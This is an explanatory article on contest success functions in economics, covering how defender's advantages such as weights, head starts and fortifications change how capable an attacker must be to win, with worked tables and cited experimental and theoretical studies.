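# Contest models with a built-in defender's advantage, and how capable an attacker must be to overcome it

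## How contest success functions work and where a defender's advantage enters

A contest success function is a rule that converts both sides' efforts into each side's probability of winning. Economists and political scientists use them to study wars, lawsuits, election campaigns, lobbying, patent races and sport. In all of these, rivals spend resources to beat each other, and spending more improves a side's chances without guaranteeing the result. The best-known version comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who used it in 1980 to study rent-seeking, in which people bid for a political favour.

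In many contests, one side starts with an advantage. An army may have to attack troops who hold prepared positions, and a new political party may face an incumbent whom every voter already knows. Some contest success functions include such an advantage, which lets us calculate how much more capable an attacker must be to overcome it. Researchers have recently applied the same tools to artificial intelligence. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026), for example, models a cyberattacker and a defender who both invest in AI.

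### From a lottery to the Tullock function

Let A be the attacker's effort and D the defender's, where effort means the resources a side puts into the contest. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, compare a contest success function to a production function in economics, which turns inputs into output. In a contest, the inputs are the two sides' efforts and the output is each side's probability of winning, which rises with its own effort and falls with its opponent's.

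The simplest case is a lottery. *Questions and notes on rent seeking* (2010) explains Tullock's model with two people who buy tickets. If the attacker buys A tickets, the defender buys D, and someone draws one ticket at random, the attacker wins with probability A / (A + D). An attacker with three tickets against the defender's one has a 75% chance of winning.

The same formula can arise without a lottery. Jia and colleagues describe a model of a research tournament in which firms run experiments, each experiment yields an idea of random quality, and the firm with the best idea gets the patent. Every experiment is equally likely to produce the best idea, so a firm that runs two thirds of the experiments wins two thirds of the time.

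Tullock's general form raises each effort to a power r:

Probability that the attacker wins = A^r / (A^r + D^r)

The exponent r, the decisiveness of the contest, determines how strongly the ratio of efforts affects the result. The attacker's odds of winning, which are the attacker's probability divided by the defender's, equal (A/D)^r. If the attacker puts in twice as much effort as the defender, the odds at r = 0.5 are about 1.4 to 1, and the attacker wins 59% of the time. At r = 1 the odds are 2 to 1, and the attacker wins 67% of the time. At r = 2 the odds are 4 to 1, and the attacker wins 80% of the time.

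Jia and colleagues treat r as a measure of noise. In the derivation they review, each side's performance is its effort multiplied by a random shock, and the better performance wins. A low r means the shocks vary widely. As r approaches zero, the result becomes a coin toss regardless of effort. As r grows without limit, the side with the greater effort always wins. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, points out that the Lanchester equations, a standard mathematical model of combat, belong at this extreme because they make the larger force, adjusted for fighting effectiveness, certain to win.

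Two properties of the Tullock form matter for what follows. Only the ratio of efforts counts, so doubling both sides' spending changes nothing. And a side that spends nothing is certain to lose to an opponent who spends anything at all. Hirshleifer thought the second property often unreasonable and proposed an alternative in which the difference between the efforts decides the odds:

Probability that the attacker wins = 1 / (1 + exp(c(D − A)))

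Here c is a positive constant that plays a role similar to r, and exp is the exponential function. With this form, a side that makes no effort still has some chance of winning. In Hirshleifer's view, the ratio form suits a uniform battlefield with full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness, while the difference form suits conflicts with refuges, poor information and victors who tire. Most of the literature nevertheless uses the ratio form, partly because it is easier to work with.

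### Capability as a multiplier

Two sides that spend the same amount may not get the same results from it. To allow for this, replace A with kA:

Probability that the attacker wins = (kA)^r / ((kA)^r + D^r)

The capability multiplier k is how many times as much a unit of the attacker's effort achieves as a unit of the defender's, before any defender's advantage. An attacker with k = 2 who matches the defender's effort has the same chance of winning as an attacker with k = 1 who puts in twice as much. Hirshleifer mentioned such an "effectiveness coefficient" in 1989 but left it out for simplicity. Many later authors include one as a weight on A^r, rather than inside the power as in (kA)^r, and the two versions agree only when r = 1. A weight of 4 on A^r is equivalent to k = 2 if r = 2, and to k = 16 if r = 0.5.

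Putting capability into k is a modelling choice, since greater intelligence could instead reduce the noise in a contest or change r. Published models differ on this. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) gives each contestant its own exponent and its own efficiency. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states racing to build an AI far beyond human ability, and keeps the capability gap between them separate from uncertainty about the technology. In Bono's function, the attacker's AI strengthens the attack and also makes each unit of the defender's AI less effective. A single multiplier on A cannot fully represent the second effect, because its size depends on how much AI the defender has deployed.

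The unit of effort also matters. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, note that an analyst can measure investment in a conflict by the resources spent, the capabilities those resources buy, or the welfare the spender gives up. For a ground invasion, resources might be measured in dollars and capabilities in "Armored Division Equivalents", a count of forces adjusted for quality. A multiplier for the attacker's superiority makes sense when effort is measured in dollars or hours of work, but it would count that superiority twice if the measure already included quality.

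### Where the defender's advantage enters

A defender's advantage can enter through the weight on effort, a fixed head start, or the rule that combines several fronts. The defence weight b multiplies the defender's side of the formula, and b = 1 means no advantage. A head start h is a fixed amount of defence that counts even if the defender makes no effort. Fronts are separate contests whose results together decide the conflict. In an all-fronts contest the attacker must win every front, and in a one-front contest a single win is enough. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) surveys both head starts, which it calls "favoritism", and rules for combining fronts.

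### The required advantage

The required advantage is the smallest capability multiplier that gives the attacker a stated probability of winning, s. In the Tullock form it takes two steps to find. A probability of s is the same as odds of s/(1 − s), so the attacker needs (kA/D)^r to equal s/(1 − s). Solving for k gives

k = (D/A) × (s/(1 − s))^(1/r)

The first factor makes up for any difference in spending. The second is the further advantage needed to win reliably, and it depends heavily on r. When both sides spend the same and the defender has no built-in advantage, the required advantage is as follows.

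| Attacker's probability of winning | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 9 | 3 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 81 | 9 | 3 |
| 99% | 9,801 | 99 | 9.9 |

In this model, an attacker who accepts an even chance of winning only needs to match the defender, whatever the value of r. To be 99% sure of winning, the attacker must be about 10 times as capable as the defender in a decisive contest and nearly 10,000 times as capable in a noisy one. No finite multiplier makes victory certain against a defender who makes any effort. Luck therefore protects the weaker side even before the model includes a defender's advantage such as a wall or a head start, so a claim about how hard a defender is to beat may depend mostly on r.

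Scholars of international security use the term "offense-defense balance" for the relative ease of attacking and defending. Garfinkel and Dafoe define it in terms of spending, in a way meant to work for any contest success function. Their "ratio-for-success" is the defender's investment divided by the smallest investment an attacker needs to reach a given level of expected success. A larger ratio means an easier attack.

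In the Tullock form, the ratio-for-success equals the attacker's multiplier, k, divided by the required advantage at equal spending. With r = 1 and a target of 90%, an attacker no more capable than the defender (k = 1) must spend 9 times as much as the defender, so the ratio-for-success is 1/9. The required advantage at equal spending is 9. If k rises to 9, the ratio-for-success rises to 1, and the attacker can reach 90% by matching the defender's budget.

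People often express the offense-defense balance as a single figure. Garfinkel and Dafoe quote the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones, who wrote that if a state must invest $3 million to attack successfully against a defender's $1 million, the balance is 3:1. (A military rule of thumb about concentrating forces at the point of attack uses the same ratio.) Garfinkel and Dafoe object that such a figure depends on two unstated assumptions.

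Reaching a given ratio does not guarantee that the attacker wins. In the Tullock form, an equally capable attacker who spends three times as much as the defender has a 63% chance of winning at r = 0.5, 75% at r = 1 and 90% at r = 2. A 3:1 requirement is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the probability of success.

The other assumption is that the ratio stays the same at every scale, so that if $3 million just offsets $1 million, $6 million just offsets $2 million. This is true of the Tullock form, where only ratios matter, but not of contests in general. In Hirshleifer's difference form, if $3 million against $1 million gives the attacker a 75% chance, then $6 million against $2 million gives 90%, because the gap in spending has doubled. Garfinkel and Dafoe's own models of invasion and cyberattack also produce ratios that change with scale. A ratio is therefore usable only when given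 with a probability of success and a level of defensive spending.

### Given efforts and chosen efforts

All of these calculations take the two efforts as given. In practice each side decides how much to spend, based on what the prize is worth to it and what effort costs, and the defender may decide badly. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which applies the offense-defense balance to cybersecurity, cautions that results favouring the defender assume companies will actually invest in defence.

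Contest models usually predict each side's effort by finding a Nash equilibrium, a pair of efforts such that neither side could do better by changing its own effort alone. *The Solution to the Tullock Rent-Seeking Game When R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1993) sets out the calculation for Tullock's original game, where two equally capable players compete for a prize they value equally and pay their bids whether they win or lose. Each player raises its bid until one more dollar would add exactly one dollar to its expected winnings. For r up to 2, this happens when each spends r/4 of the prize. With an $8 prize and r = 1, each spends $2. A higher r makes the contest more decisive and increases spending, and at r = 2 the players together spend the whole value of the prize.

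Above r = 2 the rule fails. At r = 3 it implies that each player spends $6 on the $8 prize, and either would do better to bid nothing. But if one bids nothing, the other can win with a tiny bid, which gives the first player a reason to bid again. Baye and colleagues prove that an equilibrium still exists when players must bid in whole units, though they may have to choose their bids at random. This helps explain an earlier laboratory experiment by Millner and Pratt. Their subjects spent $2.24 on average at r = 1, close to the predicted $2, but only $3.34 at r = 3.

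Unequal capability changes how much each side spends. *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power*, a set of university course notes, works through the case of r = 1 with a multiplier k on one side and finds that both sides still spend the same amount, k/(1 + k)² of the prize. That is 25% each at k = 1 and 9% each at k = 9, where the stronger side wins 90% of the time. Both spend less when the contest is lopsided because extra effort does little to change the result. The table of required advantages assumes equal spending, which is also what the two sides would choose at r = 1 with equal stakes and costs and enough money on both sides.

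The two sides no longer spend equal amounts when their stakes or budgets differ. If the prize is worth twice as much to the defender as to the attacker, the same calculation has the defender spending twice as much as the attacker, and the capability advantage the attacker needs doubles. This applies to a defender fighting for survival against an attacker with less to gain. A small defender budget, by contrast, helps the attacker. If the prize is worth 100 to both sides, they are equally capable, and the defender can afford to spend only 4, then by the formula in the course notes the attacker spends 16 and wins 80% of the time.

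The form of the function also affects whether the two sides fight. Under the ratio form, peace, with both sides spending nothing, is never an equilibrium, because the smallest effort by either side would raise its chance of winning from 50% to 100%. For a similar reason, neither side ever gives up entirely. Under the difference form, peace can be an equilibrium, and so can one side giving up. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The side with more at stake spends about 66, and the other does best by spending nothing and accepting a 7% chance of winning.

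## Weighted effort and head starts: two ways to favour the defender

A contest can combine a weight on one side's effort with a fixed head start. Kirkegaard (2008), in *Favoritism in Contests*, found both in the rules of a Canadian research council. The council normally gave 60% of an applicant's score for past research and 40% for the proposed project, but it reversed the weights for recent PhDs when that raised their score. An established scholar had a head start from earlier work, while a new scholar could gain one and a half times as much from the same improvement to the proposal. Kirkegaard argues that neither advantage cancels the other. A head start mainly affects who chooses to compete, and a weight affects how the competitors rank.

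### Weighting the defender's effort

With a weight b on the defender's side, the Tullock form becomes

Probability that the attacker wins = (kA)^r / ((kA)^r + bD^r)

The attacker's odds are now (kA/D)^r / b, so the weight divides the odds by b at every level of effort. With b = 3, an attacker who would otherwise have an even chance wins 25% of the time, and one who would otherwise win 90% of the time wins 75%. The required advantage is now:

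k = (D/A) × (b × s/(1 − s))^(1/r)

For b = 3 and equal spending, the results are as follows.

| Attacker's probability of winning | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 3 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 729 | 27 | 5.2 |

The weight b multiplies the advantage an attacker needs by b^(1/r), whatever the target probability. For a threefold weight, that factor is 9 in the noisiest of these contests and only 1.7 in the most decisive. When r is low, extra capability improves the attacker's odds slowly, so the attacker needs much more of it to offset the weight.

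As with capability, it matters whether the 3 is inside or outside the power. If high ground makes each defender as effective as three, the defender's term is (3D)^r, and the required advantage is three times its unweighted value for every r. An even chance then requires an advantage of 3, and a 90% chance requires 243, 27 or 9 for r = 1/2, 1 or 2. Estimating the defender's advantage from how often attackers win therefore gives a different quantity from asking how many attackers it takes to offset one defender.

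### What each side spends, in theory and in the laboratory

Two sides with equal stakes and costs spend the same amount, even if a weight favours the defender or their capabilities differ. Suppose the prize is worth V to both sides, a unit of effort costs each of them 1, and the attacker currently wins with probability p. One more unit of attack raises p by r·p(1 − p)/A, and one more unit of defence lowers it by r·p(1 − p)/D. Each side stops when another unit would add exactly 1 to its expected winnings, so A and D both equal r·p(1 − p)·V. The weight changes p, which affects both efforts equally. Since the efforts are equal, the attacker's odds are k^r/b.

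With r = 1 and b = 3, an attacker no more capable than the defender wins 25% of the time, and each side spends about 19% of the prize's value. At k = 3 the contest is even again and each spends 25%. At k = 27 the attacker wins 90% of the time and each spends 9%. A weight reduces spending when the two sides are equally capable, but increases it when the attacker is much stronger, because it then brings the two sides closer together.

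This calculation fails when the contest is both decisive and lopsided. The weaker side expects to gain from fighting only if r times the stronger side's probability of winning is less than 1. At r = 2, a side whose opponent has a 90% chance of winning would do better to make no effort. No pair of fixed efforts is then an equilibrium, so the 5.2 in the table holds for equal efforts but not for the efforts the two sides would choose.

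Fonseca (2007), in *An experimental investigation of asymmetric contests*, tested the equal-spending result with r = 1. In each of 30 rounds, a "strong" player faced a randomly chosen "weak" one. Each received 300 units of experimental currency and could bid any part of it for a prize of 200. Both lost their bids, whoever won. Each unit bid added 7 balls to a virtual bag for the strong player or 3 for the weak player, and the computer drew one ball to pick the winner. In theory, both players should bid 42 and the strong player should win 70% of the time. Players with equal weights should bid 50.

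Strong players bid 116 on average in the first ten rounds and weak players 101. By the last ten rounds, the averages had fallen to 62 and 61, a difference easily explained by chance, while players with equal weights still bid 85. As the theory predicted, the two sides bid about the same amount, and both bid less than players in an even contest, but the actual bids were roughly one and a half times the predicted ones.

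The averages were equal, but individual players mostly bid either high or low. In those last ten rounds, nearly a third of the weak players' bids were 20 or lower, while the strong players' bids clustered in two ranges, 0 to 20 and 81 to 100. The overbidding also reduced the value of the advantage. Given the bids they made and faced, strong players could expect to earn about 74 per round instead of the predicted 98, and weak players about 3 instead of 18.

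In another version, the strong player bid first and the weak player saw that bid before responding. In theory, the strong player bids 86 and the weak player gives up. Actual opening bids averaged 64 in the last ten rounds. In about two fifths of the pairings, the strong player opened with a bid between 60 and 100 and the weak player bid zero or close to it, but many other weak players responded with very large bids, at a loss to themselves. A defender who relies on a visible advantage to deter attack needs the attacker to respond to it rationally, and a substantial minority of Fonseca's subjects did not.

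### The axioms behind the weighted form

Economists have justified the weighted formula by showing that it follows from a few general conditions. Yu (2026), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, restates the conditions Stergios Skaperdas used in 1996 to derive the Tullock form. More effort must raise a contestant's chance of winning. If two contestants swap efforts, they must swap chances (anonymity). Multiplying every effort by the same factor must leave all chances unchanged (homogeneity, or scale invariance). The relative chances of any group of contestants must stay the same if the others drop out (Luce's choice axiom). Only the Tullock form meets all four conditions. Skaperdas also derived Hirshleifer's difference form. *New contest success functions* (2014) notes that this form requires translation invariance instead of scale invariance, meaning that adding the same amount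 to every effort must leave all chances unchanged.

Anonymity rules out a built-in advantage for either side. Riis and Clark (1997), in *Contest success functions*, dropped this condition, kept the others, and obtained the Tullock form with a separate weight for each contestant. A weight is therefore the only kind of advantage the remaining conditions allow.

The argument is weaker for a duel between one attacker and one defender. Luce's choice axiom compares a contest with a smaller version of itself, and a two-player contest has no smaller version. Yu points out that the proofs need at least three contestants and that counterexamples exist for two. In a duel, any rule in which the attacker's chance of winning rises with the ratio A/D satisfies the remaining conditions. The weighted form is then a convenient choice, or one carried over from larger contests, and another rule could give different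 predictions for very capable attackers.

### Adding a head start

With r = 1, a head start for the defender gives

Probability that the attacker wins = kA / (kA + D + h)

and the required advantage is k = ((D + h)/A) × s/(1 − s). The head start has the same effect as a weight of 1 + h/D, which shrinks towards 1 as the defender's own effort grows. The table shows this for h = 2 when both sides make the same effort.

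| Effort on each side | Attacker's chance if k = 1 | k for a 50% chance | k for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 3 | 27 |
| 10 | 45% | 1.2 | 10.8 |
| 100 | 49.5% | 1.02 | 9.2 |

A weight of b = 3 would give the figures in the first row at every level of effort. The two kinds of advantage may look identical to someone who observes only small conflicts, but they lead to very different predictions for a large one.

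With a head start, doubling both efforts changes the odds. This violates homogeneity, so the axioms behind the weighted form exclude head starts. Yu replaces homogeneity with a condition on the effect of effort, measured as the percentage by which a rival's chance falls when a contestant goes from no effort to its actual effort. For any two contestants, the ratio of these percentages must stay the same when all efforts grow by the same factor. Each contestant's term in the formula then becomes a weighted power of effort plus a constant, so weights and head starts can appear together. Yu notes that critics could previously object that head starts were ad hoc, because researchers had added them to the formula without deriving them.

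Yu's proof also suggests picturing the formula as a two-stage contest. With probability (kA + D)/(kA + D + h), effort decides the result as in an ordinary lottery. Otherwise nobody's effort succeeds, and the defender wins because it has the head start. The head start decides the result half the time in the table's first row and about 1% of the time in its last row.

Papers also differ on where they add the constant h. *Biased contests for symmetric players* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2016) lists several versions, including one that adds it before effort is raised to the power r, as in (D + h)^r, and one that adds it afterwards, as in D^r + h. The two are the same when r = 1. At other values of r, h in the first version is still an amount of defence already in place, which is easier to interpret when h stands for something physical like a wall.

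### How a head start replaces the defender's own effort

The table above holds efforts fixed. When the defender can choose how much to spend, a small head start may not protect it any better. Franke, Leininger and Wasser (2018), in *Optimal Favoritism in All-Pay Auctions and Lottery Contests*, work out the equilibrium for r = 1 with any combination of weights and head starts. A contestant who makes some effort of its own aims for the same total with or without a head start, so it subtracts the head start from what it would have spent.

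The defender wants a total defence, D + h, of kV/(1 + k)². If the head start h is smaller than that, the defender makes up the difference, so the attacker faces the same total as it would without a head start. The head start therefore saves the defender money but leaves the attacker's chance of winning at k/(1 + k).

A head start h improves the defender's chances only when it is larger than the total effort the defender would otherwise have chosen. The defender then spends nothing, and the attacker responds optimally to h alone, winning with probability 1 − √(h/(kV)). If kV is no larger than h, the attacker stays out. To win with probability s, the attacker needs an advantage k of s/(1 − s) when h is at most s(1 − s)V, and h/(V(1 − s)²) when h is larger.

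| Head start as a share of the prize's value | k for a 50% chance | k for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 9 |
| 5% | 1 | 9 |
| 25% | 1 | 25 |
| 100% | 4 | 100 |

A head start worth a quarter of the prize still leaves an equally capable attacker with an even chance, because the defender would have provided that much defence anyway. The same head start does help against an attacker who would otherwise win 90% of the time. Against that attacker, the defender would choose a total defence of only 9% of the prize's value, since more would hardly improve its chances, so the head start commits it to more defence than it would choose. Head starts are therefore most useful against attackers whom the defender would otherwise largely give up resisting.

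Complete substitution depends on a constant cost per unit of effort. Damianov, Sanders and Yildizparlak's *Asymmetric endogenous prize contests* studies the case where each further unit costs more than the last. The side without the head start then works harder than its opponent but does not catch up. Suppose, for example, that an effort of x costs x², the prize is worth 36, the two sides are equally capable and the defender has a head start of 3. In equilibrium the attacker makes an effort of 2 and the defender an effort of 1, for a total defence of 4, and the attacker wins one time in three. The defender cuts its own effort by less than the head start because its first units of effort cost so little.

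Drugov and Ryvkin's results imply that a slight weight in a Tullock contest between equals leaves total spending almost unchanged, whereas a slight head start reduces it. Franke and colleagues conclude that, at r = 1, an organiser who wants to maximise effort should use weights and no head starts, because any head start can be replaced with a weight that produces more effort.

### When the higher effort always wins

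In a contest without luck, known as an all-pay auction, the organiser should prefer head starts. The attacker wins whenever its score, kA, exceeds the defender's, D + h. It will not spend more than V, the value it places on the prize, so its score will not exceed kV. If kV is below h, the attacker stays out and the defender spends nothing.

*Investment in the Absence of Property Rights* (Konrad, 2002) analyses such a contest between an incumbent and a rival, with both a head start and a difference in efficiency. When kV exceeds h, both sides must choose their effort at random. If the rival knew what the incumbent would spend, it would spend either just enough to win or nothing, and in both cases the incumbent would want to change its effort. If the two are equally efficient and the head start is half the value of the prize, the rival stays out half the time, otherwise spends between half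 and all of the prize's value, and wins 37.5% of all contests.

Konrad assumes that the rival is no more efficient than the incumbent, but the same all-pay game can also be solved for more capable attackers. With a head start equal to the entire value of the prize, an attacker needs k = 1.6 for an even chance and k = 5 for a 90% chance. The same head start at r = 1 requires 4 and 100. Without any head start, the all-pay figures are 1 and 5, so this head start doesn't change the advantage an attacker needs to win 90% of the time. Once k exceeds 1 + h/V, the attacker can beat the highest score that the defender would find worth reaching. It adds enough to every bid to cancel the head start and wins as often as if there were none, though it spends more effort per win.

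A head start in a decisive contest thus works mainly as a threshold. It keeps out attackers who are too weak or care too little about the prize, but gives much less protection against those strong enough to clear it. Kirkegaard finds a similar pattern when each side knows only its own valuation of the prize. A head start drives out rivals with low valuations but, unlike a weight, does not change how the remaining rivals rank against each other.

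The threshold also depends on the size of the prize, which an incumbent may be able to influence. In Konrad's model, an uncontested incumbent keeps the whole prize. A contested one can expect to gain h + (1 − k)V, and so gains nothing from a more valuable prize if the rival is equally efficient. The incumbent may therefore increase the prize only until kV equals h, the point at which a challenge is just not worthwhile. Konrad uses this to help explain why some dictators neglect roads and schools, because a richer country would be more worth seizing. Unlike a fixed head start, which protects only a small prize, a weight gives protection that grows with the prize.

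### Head starts in the difference form

The fading of a head start is partly a feature of the ratio form. In Hirshleifer's difference form, the attacker's probability of winning becomes

1 / (1 + exp(c(D + h − kA)))

and the head start divides the attacker's odds by exp(ch), whatever the efforts. If c = 1 and h = 1.1, an equally capable attacker who matches the defender's effort has about a 25% chance whether each side spends 1 or 100. In terms of odds, the head start behaves like a weight of 3 and does not fade.

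The capability advantage the attacker needs, k, still falls as both sides spend more. It equals (D + h + ln(s/(1 − s))/c)/A, where ln is the natural logarithm. For an even chance, the attacker needs k = 2.1 when each side spends 1, k = 1.11 when each spends 10 and k = 1.01 when each spends 100, so at the highest of these levels a 1% edge in capability is enough to close a gap of 1.1. Whether the defender's advantage "fades" therefore depends on whether one measures it by the attacker's chance at equal capability or by the capability needed to overcome it.

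The difference form suits some contests better than others. In this example, an attacker who makes no effort against an idle defender still wins 25% of the time. That could describe an election, where an unknown candidate can beat an incumbent by luck even if neither campaigns. It makes little sense for an invasion, because an army that never marches cannot take a city.

### When the attack damages the prize

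A defender can also have an advantage without a weight or head start when attacking reduces the value of the prize. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (Betto and Thomas, 2023) models an invasion of a territory worth V to both sides. The side with the higher effort wins for certain, and each unit of attack destroys part of the territory's value. The winner keeps what remains.

If attack and defence cost the same per unit, and each unit of attack destroys at least as much value as it costs, the defender is more than twice as likely to win as the attacker. The attacker's chance of winning falls as attacks become more destructive. It is 47% if damage is a tenth of cost, 38% if it is half, 31% if the two are equal and 23% if damage is double. As damage approaches zero, the contest becomes even.

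The advantage arises because only the attacker's choices affect the damage. A larger attack is more likely to succeed but leaves less to win, so each unit of force reduces a successful attacker's gain through both the cost of deploying it and the damage it does. When damage equals cost, an attack costing half of V destroys the other half, so even certain victory would bring no gain and the attacker never uses more force than that. The defender's effort does not damage the territory, so the defender has more reason to hold on to it. In equilibrium, the attacker does not attack 31% of the time, and when it does attack, it wins 44% of the time. Because its average gain is zero, Betto and Thomas infer that even a small fixed penalty for starting a war would be an effective deterrent.

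Strategists usually attribute the defender's advantage to the attacker's long supply lines and the difficulty of holding seized land. Betto and Thomas offer their model as an alternative explanation, but it does not apply to every destructive contest. Damianov and colleagues study a contest in which luck can affect the outcome and the prize shrinks as the two sides' combined strength grows. They find that destruction can make the result either more or less even.

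In the Betto and Thomas model, greater capability can raise the attacker's chance of winning only so far. Suppose that greater capability makes each unit of attack cheaper but no less destructive, and that a unit of attack destroys as much value as a unit of defence costs. Solving the model for this case shows that the attacker needs an advantage of about 2.8 for an even chance of winning. As k grows without limit, that chance approaches 63% and never reaches 90%. The attacker could overwhelm the defender, but doing so would ruin the prize, so it holds back and sometimes loses. The limit disappears if greater capability also makes the attack more precise, or if the attacker does not care what condition the prize is in.

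## Fortification: defences built before the attack

A city builds its walls before an army arrives, and the army can see them before deciding whether to attack. Fortification is therefore a two-move contest in which the defender irreversibly commits an effort D, and the attacker sees D before choosing an effort A. The order matters because an attacker who sees a strong enough defence may decide the prize is not worth fighting for.

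### The attacker's decision

Take the case of r = 1. The attacker values the prize at V and pays 1 for each unit of effort, so an attack of size A brings an expected gain of

V × kA/(kA + bD) − A

One more unit of attack adds V × kbD/(kA + bD)² to the first term. The attacker stops when this equals 1, the cost of the unit, which happens when

kA + bD = √(kbDV)

At A = 0, the first unit of attack adds kV/(bD). If that is less than 1, even the smallest attack loses money, so the attacker attacks only if kV exceeds bD. When it does attack, the defender survives with probability bD/(kA + bD), which equals √(bD/(kV)). The attacker therefore wins with probability

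1 − √(bD/(kV))

and the required advantage is k = bD/(V(1 − s)²). This is the formula for a large head start, with bD in place of h.

Suppose b = 3, the defender has spent 100 on a wall, and the prize is also worth 100 to the attacker. Attacking is worthwhile only if k is above 3. The attacker needs k = 12 for an even chance of winning and k = 300 for a 90% chance.

With the same weight and equal spending, a 90% chance required only k = 27. The thresholds differ because of how much the attacker is willing to spend. At k = 27, an attacker who matched the defender's spending of 100 would win 90% of the time, but its expected prize would be only 90. It would do better to spend 22 and win 67% of the time. If the prize were worth 1,000 to the attacker, all the thresholds would fall to a tenth of their values, with k = 0.3 needed for an attack to pay, 1.2 for an even chance and 30 for a 90% chance.

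The same rule explains the predicted opening bid of 86 in Fonseca's experiment. With a prize of 200 and a weight of 7/3, the weak player gains nothing by bidding once the opening bid reaches 200 × 3/7, or about 86.

The threshold also depends on r. The table keeps b = 3 and D = V = 100.

| r | Attack pays if k is above | k for a 50% chance | k for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 72 | 16,200 |
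| 1 | 3 | 12 | 300 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 29 |

At r = 0.5, even a small effort raises the attacker's chance of winning so steeply that some attack is always worthwhile, so no fortification deters attack completely. An attacker with k = 1 exerts an effort of about 2 and wins about 5% of the time. At r = 2, a small attack achieves almost nothing, so the attacker either stays out or makes a large attack. Once k passes 3.5, the attacker exerts an effort of 50 and wins half the time.

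### Deterring an attack and surviving one

To deter an attack completely at r = 1, the defender must build a wall of kV/b, which grows in proportion to the attacker's capability. In the example, the wall must be 100 against an attacker with k = 3, 1,000 against k = 30 and 10,000 against k = 300. The last wall costs 100 times the prize's value to the attacker. Doubling b halves the cost. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, likewise finds that deterrence takes few arms when the defence has a large advantage.

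A wall that no longer deters an attack may still repel it. The wall of 100 stops deterring at k = 3, but an attacker with k = 4 wins only 13% of the time. The attacker's capability must quadruple to halve the defender's chance of survival. A wall a quarter of the size needed for deterrence limits the attacker to an even chance of winning, though this smaller wall must also grow in proportion to k.

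Deterrence works only on an attacker who weighs the cost, as some of Fonseca's subjects failed to do. An attacker determined to spend 100 whatever the odds would win half the time at k = 3, where a calculating attacker would still not attack. Estimates of how capable an attacker must be therefore depend on whether they are based on what it could do or what it would find worthwhile.

### How much protection a defender will buy

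The models so far take the defences as given. In *Swords or Plowshares?*, Grossman and Kim (1995) ask how much fortification people would choose to build, and whether they could end up with fully secure property and no offensive weapons. 東 (2012) restates their model in *領有権をめぐる紛争と生産性格差*, a Japanese working paper on territorial disputes, and extends it to countries with different technologies.

Two countries each start with resources, which they can use for production, for fortifications or for weapons to seize the other's territory. Both build their fortifications first. Each then sees what the other has built and divides its remaining resources between weapons and production. Each country keeps a share of its territory given by the formula for r = 1, and fighting destroys a fraction d of whatever the attacker seizes.

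The solution is simplest when d = 0 and the two economies are equally productive. By spending D on defences, a defender who also values the prize at V can expect to keep V√(bD/(kV)). The last unit spent on defences large enough to deter an attack protects territory worth b/(2k), so the defender buys full security only if k is at most b/2. Against a stronger attacker, it spends bV/(4k) and survives with probability b/(2k). The table shows these results for b = 3 and V = 100 and compares them with a contest in which both sides choose their efforts simultaneously.

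| k | Wall needed to deter | Wall the defender builds | Attacker's chance | Attacker's chance if both choose at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 50 | 50 | 0% | 33% |
| 3 | 100 | 25 | 50% | 50% |
| 15 | 500 | 5 | 90% | 83% |
| 30 | 1,000 | 2.5 | 95% | 91% |

An attacker needs k = 15 for a 90% chance of winning against the wall that this defender would choose, but k = 300 against a wall of 100. Old fortifications may give far more protection than a defender would now choose to build. A defender with more at stake also builds more. If it stands to lose ten times what the attacker stands to gain, it builds enough for full security up to k = 15 instead of 1.5.

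Destruction makes full security worthwhile against stronger attackers, because it reduces the attacker's gain but not the defender's loss. The limit on k becomes b/(2(1 − d)). If fighting destroys half of what the attacker seizes, the limit doubles, from 1.5 to 3 in the example.

In the extended model, the attacker's productivity matters as much as its weapons, because a more productive country gives up more output for each weapon it builds. If a country becomes ten times better at both fighting and producing, its reason to attack is no stronger than before. As 東 points out, a slowdown in a productive country's growth could therefore make it more dangerous to its neighbours. This result assumes that production can absorb any amount of resources at the same rate of return. An attacker with idle resources would give up much less output by arming.

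In this model, both sides spend more when the territory is more valuable, but its value does not change how they divide it, because the wall, unlike a fixed head start, grows with that value.

In 東's model, countries can be fully secure only if they choose fortifications before weapons. If they choose both at the same time, each always builds some weapons and neither is ever completely secure. 東 infers that defences often deter attacks from the fact that nearly every country spends on defence and few attack their neighbours. But Grossman's *The Creation of Effective Property Rights* lists other ways for property to become fully secure. Attacking may carry a large fixed cost, legal ownership or a social norm may act as a head start, or people who deal with each other repeatedly may be able to make credible promises. Peaceful borders are consistent with all of these explanations, so they are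 weak evidence for any one of them.

A defender may also put off deterrence until its position has worsened. *Predation and Accumulation* (Grossman and Kim, 1995) models two dynasties, one of which can prey on the other, over many generations. While the predators are relatively poor, their prey tolerate some losses. The predators grow richer relative to their prey, whose property becomes less secure, until one generation of the prey is better off building enough fortifications to stop the attacks. That generation's property is safe, but it accumulates capital more slowly than its predecessors because it spends so much of its wealth on fortifications.

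### When it helps to commit first

In the basic two-move model, building first never lowers the defender's expected gain, because the defender could always choose the effort it would have made in a simultaneous contest. Building first makes the defender safer only if the defender is the stronger side. If k is below b, it builds more than it otherwise would, because a bigger wall discourages the attacker. If k is above b, it builds less, because a smaller wall draws a smaller attack. At k = 15 in the example, the defender's effort is 5 instead of 14, and the attacker's is 9 instead of 14. The defender is more likely to lose, but the effort it saves outweighs the increase in its expected loss.

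A strong attacker also gains from this arrangement, but a weak one would do better to attack before the defences are built. The order of moves may therefore be part of the contest. *Perfectly Secure Property Rights and Production Inefficiencies in Tullock Contests* (Kolmar, 2008) treats it that way and works out which order the two sides would settle on.

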